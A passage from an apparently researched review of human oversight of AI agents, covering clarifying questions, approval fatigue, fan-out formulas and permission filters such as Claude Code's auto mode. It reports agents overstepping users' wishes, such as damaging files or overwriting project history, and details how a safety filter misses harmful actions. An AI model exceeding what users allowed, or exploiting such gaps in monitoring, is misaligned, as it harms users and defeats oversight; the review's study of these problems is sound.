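People were no more satisfied after good questions than after no questions, and they were less satisfied when the first question was poor, even if a good one followed. The differences are small compared with the spread of the ratings, and the researchers do not mark any of them as statistically significant. The comparison is also uneven, because a search needed at least two queries to fall into one of the last four rows, and searches with questions averaged about six queries, compared with fewer than two for searches without any. Some of the extra queries came from the questions themselves, since clicking an answer submitted a new query. But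 searches that take many attempts are also more frustrating, which could lower the ratings regardless of the questions' quality.

People could partly protect themselves from the poor questions by ignoring them. They clicked an answer to about 26 per cent of the poor questions, compared with 63 per cent of the good ones. They could skip a question because the search results stayed visible below the panel. An agent that stops work until it gets a reply does not give its user that choice.

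*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, a 2020 analysis of logs from a commercial search engine, found a more favourable result. Sessions in which people used the clarification panel showed 16.6 per cent less dissatisfaction than the engine's average. The paper cautions that this comparison is not fully representative. People chose whether to use the panel, and those who did may have had searches that a question could help with.

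People also give wrong answers, unlike the simulated users in most experiments with agents. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), shoppers looking for a particular product answered between 11 and 21 questions on average, and 12 to 17 per cent of their answers were wrong about the product they were supposed to find. At that error rate, the question about the non-refundable ticket would save the traveller 14 to 17 minutes on average instead of 24.

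### Less checking after a question

A question can also change how carefully people treat the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with a chat assistant, such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before it answered.

Each person made three decisions, and two of the assistant's three answers contained a planted mistake that broke a requirement in the instructions. In one case, the person needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether she wanted to install it herself or have someone do it, then recommended a lock that suited her reply but would take two weeks to arrive. She could find the mistake by comparing the answer with the list of requirements beside it.

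| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 s | 55 s |
| Time spent evaluating it | 81 s | 60 s |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better, but they also checked less and accepted more mistakes. They accepted 60 per cent of answers with a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43 per cent when the mistake was in a part that the assistant had not asked about. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question gives people a general sense that the assistant has understood them, which they extend to matters they never discussed. The lock example suggests, more specifically, that a person who sees the assistant honour her preference assumes that it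 has handled the rest of that item correctly too.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. The assistant learned a preference from its questions and followed it, so its answers fit better than those in the other group, where people got one of two options at random. The better fit does not explain why people also accepted more answers that broke a stated requirement, though it may have made some of them willing to overlook the violation.

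Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Asking raised acceptance by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for flawed ones. If one answer in ten is flawed, then for every hundred answers, asking leads people to accept 13.5 more correct ones and 1.3 more flawed ones. Asking would then do more harm than good only if accepting a flawed answer does more than about ten times as much harm as accepting a correct one unchanged does good. That probably isn't true when choosing earbuds, but it could be when signing a year's lease. In the experiment, two answers in three were flawed, so people had many more errors to miss than they would with a good assistant. The answers also came from prepared paragraphs, and the choices had no consequences for the participants.

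Zheng's results show a cost that the decision models leave out. It occurs after the user has replied, and she is unlikely to notice it, so asking her how annoying the question was would not reveal it. An agent could reduce this cost by listing the user's fixed requirements next to its answer and showing how the answer meets each one, though Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

### Robots that asked people for help

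Research on machines that ask people questions is older than language models. In 2010, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz had 24 people teach simple concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon. The robot asked a question on every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when its teacher invited one. All three approaches led to better learning than never asking, and people preferred them, but each had drawbacks. The teachers had no other task, so the study could not show how much the questions would have disrupted someone at work.

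Rosenthal and Veloso studied that problem with robots that ran errands in a university office building. The robots had no arms and sometimes lost track of their position, so they had to ask people nearby for help, such as pressing an elevator button. Unlike a teacher or a supervisor, these people had their own work. Several were willing to help, but their schedules limited when they could, and the nearest person was often unavailable. Rosenthal and Veloso therefore had the robot plan its route partly by where it was likely to find someone free. An office agent faces a similar choice when several people could answer its question, because the colleague who knows the answer may be the one it should least interrupt.

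Newer systems for physical work offer help instead of asking for it. *Pro²Assist* (2026) follows someone through a multi-step task, using sensors that share the wearer's point of view, and gives the next instruction when it seems due. Three of the 20 people who tried it mentioned needless interruptions but did not mind them, because most were reminders that came a little early. One person who already knew the task found it unhelpful to wait for an instruction on a short, simple step. Someone who knows what to do next loses more by waiting than a beginner does, so a single delay setting is unlikely to suit both.

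The same 20 people also compared the system with three alternatives by watching videos of the help each one gave. Viewers can judge whether an instruction is relevant and roughly on time, but not how much it would have disturbed them while their hands were full.

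## Overseers who answer many approval requests or many agents

An overseer is a person responsible for checking and correcting what one or more agents do. Unlike someone who asks an assistant to help her choose earbuds, who has one conversation to follow and knows what she wants from it, an overseer may receive requests from several agents working on different jobs. Many of these requests are for permission to take a step she did not think of herself, and she should approve nearly all of them. Her job is to catch the rare request she should refuse, which may look much like the others.

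An overseer whose job is answering requests may have no other task to return to. Her agents lose time while they wait for her, and she loses time switching between their problems, but the largest loss comes from approving something harmful. A developer who runs four agents while writing code herself faces all these losses. An interruption budget doesn't help much, because an agent can't skip a required approval to stay within a limit.

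### How many agents one person can serve

Robot designers needed to know how many machines one person could direct. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a formula for this number, which they call the fan-out (FO). It depends on the neglect time, NT, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. It also depends on the interaction time, IT, which is how long the person needs to get the robot going again. Each robot takes IT minutes of the person's attention out of every NT + IT, so

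FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If an AI agent works for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes 2 minutes to answer, the agent needs a person's attention for 2 minutes out of every 22, so one person can serve 11 agents. At any moment, ten agents are working while the person answers the eleventh.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: deciding which robot needs attention next, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what to do about its problem, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command is a minor part. A one-click "approve" button therefore saves an overseer little time, and deciding which agent needs attention next takes longer as the number of agents grows.

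How long an agent runs unattended also depends on the person overseeing it. Olsen and Wood initially measured how long a robot could run by itself, and found that this measure consistently overestimated how long users left it alone. Users stepped in when they saw a dead end ahead, and gave short instructions when they did not trust the robot with long ones. An overseer who doubts an agent will likewise check on it before it asks for anything.

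The formula counts only the time an answer takes, not whether the answer is right. An overseer who spends 5 seconds on each request instead of 2 minutes could serve 241 agents by this calculation. Anyone who uses fan-out to set staffing needs a separate measure of how many bad requests the overseer approves.

### Waiting for the overseer

The original formula also assumes that no agent ever waits its turn. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a wait time, WT, for people supervising drones:

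FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

WT covers the time a drone waits while the person deals with another drone or before she notices that it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell count the time she takes to regain context as part of IT, but counting it as WT would give the same fan-out because both are in the denominator. If the overseer in the example needs one more minute to recall what each agent was doing, the fan-out is 20/3 + 1, or 7.67, so she can serve seven agents instead of 11. That minute resembles a resumption lag, except that the unfinished work is the agent's and not her own.

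Queues can take even more time. Suppose the agents' runs average 20 minutes and her answers average 2 minutes, with both varying randomly (exponentially distributed). By a standard queueing calculation, if she takes on all 11 agents, requests wait an average of a little over 4 minutes before she starts on them, and only 8.4 agents are working on average. With seven agents, the average wait falls to about 1.7 minutes.

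Cummings and Mitchell tested their correction on 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. On average, a drone waited 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds for its supervisor to notice a problem. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

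The smallest drop came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. This reverses the rule that an unanswered approval request counts as a refusal. People still missed problems that the software did not flag. Users of another version, which recommended ways to relieve busy periods, became so absorbed in the recommendations that they lost track of the drones. An overseer who only answers requests runs a similar risk, since an agent that has misunderstood its job may not ask for anything.

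Even the corrected number is an upper limit. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Staying within 70 per cent allows seven agents in the example with 2-minute requests and no waiting, and five with 3-minute requests. Perkins (2025) argues in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that existing fan-out models are often inaccurate and too optimistic, partly because their variables mix what the robot can do with how the person behaves.

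Most agents don't yet work unattended for close to 20 minutes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in its coding agent, Claude Code, lasts about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is stopped by the user. If a reply takes 15 seconds, the formula gives a fan-out of four. The average turn must be longer than the median, because a few turns last more than 45 minutes. One engineer in Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to.

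### Habituation to warnings

People pay less attention to signals that they see often and that seldom matter, an effect called habituation. Vance, Anderson and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they repeatedly saw security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones became less likely to heed permission warnings. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in both experiments.

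Ancker and colleagues studied alerts in the electronic records of 112 primary-care clinicians in 2017. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same visit. Acceptance fell by 10 per cent for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders. Patients who trigger many reminders may have more complicated conditions, so some refusals may have been sound. The study found no sign that clinicians grew tired of a newly introduced alert over time. Repeating an uninformative alert seems to do more harm than months of using the system.

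Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger test with an agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what it described as a coding study. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

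Habituation could explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but even the fresh testers missed five dangerous commands in six, so habituation within the session can't explain most of the failures. The testers were working in a test environment on someone else's project, so they had little to lose, and they may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their own work. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

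### How often people say yes

Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the share as 93 per cent, and the August 2026 announcement gives it as 97 per cent. In the August figures, users also reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval before starting a larger job.

A careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If one request in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 per cent of all requests. Rejection rates for plans and permission prompts are also not directly comparable, because a user may reject a harmless plan just to change a detail. Still, a plan describes something the user has an opinion about in words she can follow, while a permission prompt often shows a command whose effects she has to work out.

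Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have either used a mode that skips all permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Independent evidence is more limited but supports the same conclusion. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see and review, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure what happened behind the scenes. They considered an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running, and they looked less closely when pressed for time or when they trusted the agent. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as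 a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The sample is small, and people may overstate how carefully they read.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what would happen. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. These reports can't be used to estimate how often approval goes wrong, because nobody counted the sessions in which it went well.

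### What changes with experience

Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approve all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They do so in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent rather than a loss of interest. New users check each step in advance, so they seldom need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. But an agent that does not stop for approval does more in each turn that a user might interrupt, so the rate of interruptions per turn could rise even if people were watching no more closely. The figures also compare new users with people who kept using the product, and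 those who disliked it had probably left.

People who know a subject well also delegate more at a time. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, an instruction from a novice led the agent to take about five actions, and one from an expert led it to take about 12. A language model judged expertise from how the person wrote about the task. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Permission prompts mostly concern how to do the task, which people otherwise mostly leave to the agent.

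Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that measures software teams' productivity, also uses records from Claude Code. It classes supervision as low if a person is active for no more than 30 per cent of a turn. Supervision was low in 9 per cent of turns in the shortest group, which covers nine turns in ten, and in 83 per cent of turns in the longest. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because 5 minutes of attention is half of a 10-minute turn but a twelfth of an hour-long one. The records also don't show whether a person was stopping an agent or giving it more information. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real sessions with coding agents, could let researchers outside these companies check such figures.

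### Showing the overseer fewer requests

If people approve almost every request when they review almost all of them, showing them fewer might help. In an example with invented numbers, an agent makes 200 requests, one of which is harmful. The overseer can review all 200, or only the 20 that a filter flags as most suspicious.

| | All 200 requests | 20 chosen by a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she sees the harmful request | 100% | 80% |
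| Chance that she catches it if she sees it | 40% | 90% |
| Chance that she stops it | 40% | 72% |

The filter misses the harmful request one time in five, but the overseer still stops it far more often than if she reviewed every request, and she reads a tenth as much. If she catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests she sees, the filter only has to include the harmful request 44 per cent of the time to match reviewing everything (0.4/0.9). If the filter includes it 80 per cent of the time, she needs to catch only half of the harmful requests she sees.

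Anthropic's auto mode, introduced in March 2026, is a real filter of this kind. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check. For most other actions, a language model instructed to block when in doubt makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, then reasons more carefully about any action it flags. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

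| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgment only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

In the example with 200 requests, the quick judgment alone would send the overseer about 18, including the harmful one 93 per cent of the time. If she caught 90 per cent of the harmful requests she saw, she would stop it 84 per cent of the time. With both steps, she would see only one or two requests but would stop the harmful one about 75 per cent of the time.

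Auto mode doesn't normally pass blocked actions to a person. The agent is told that the action was blocked and looks for a safer way, and the user takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In the test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, most of which the testers had approved. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had let through and missed 6 that they had stopped. Anthropic sells the product and designed the test. The commands were also meant to be clearly dangerous, so they were probably easier for the filter to recognize than the 52 real cases.

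Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Whether fewer requests mean more attention

The 90 per cent is the weakest number in the invented example because it depends on overseers reading each request more carefully when they see fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found otherwise. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for.

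Some participants decided whether to allow each action, and others left the decisions to a model. A third group first wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted actions blocked in this group was 20 percentage points lower than among participants who decided on every action, and 14.5 points lower than with the model.

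Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Yan's counts imply that this group stopped about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, while the people who approved every step stopped about 60 per cent.

This study is a reason not to assume that fewer prompts bring better decisions, but its rules sorted actions by type, not by how suspicious they were, so a harmless purchase and an unwanted one both led to a question. Eighteen prompts are also too few to produce much habituation, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, compared with one in 200 in the example. People who had just written rules may have felt protected by them and looked less closely, although Yan did not test this.

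Standing permissions may work better when they are narrower. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that lets people limit a standing permission, for instance to e-mails sent to their own company's addresses. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with an ordinary prompt, where "Always Allow" gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool.

### What the filter leaves out

The main objection to filtering is that the filter may keep the overseer from seeing the one request that matters. A filter built on a language model similar to the agent's may share the agent's misunderstandings, whereas the overseer's mistakes are at least partly independent of the agent's. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and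 the filter took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The measured miss rate may also be too low. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be between about 10 and 30 per cent.

One response is to show the overseer a random sample of the requests the filter hid. In the example, if the filter missed the harmful request, a sample of ten from the 180 hidden requests would include it only one time in 18. This raises her chance of stopping it from 72 to about 73 per cent. The sample is more useful for measuring the filter, but at these rates it would include a missed action only about once in 18,000 requests. A company would therefore have to pool samples from many overseers, or plant harmless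 test requests that look dangerous, as Anthropic did with its testers.

A second approach is to ask in advance only about actions that nobody can undo. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. At that rate, agents would ask about one or two actions in every 200. However, a language model made the estimate by looking at single actions, and an action can appear reversible when it isn't. A user can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't undo the publication of a confidential report. Auto mode lets agents edit project files unchecked because users can inspect and reverse the edits through version control, which keeps a history of changes.

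The third approach is to review the work afterwards. An overseer can read one finished change when it suits her instead of 200 separate steps, and she can see whether the parts fit together. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners already combine the approaches, setting limits beforehand, watching some of the work as it happens and checking the result. But a final review comes too late to stop a payment or a leak, and people may review no more carefully than they answer prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Gao and colleagues in which teams merged code written jointly with AI faster than code written by people alone, and the joint code had fewer recorded reviews and comments.
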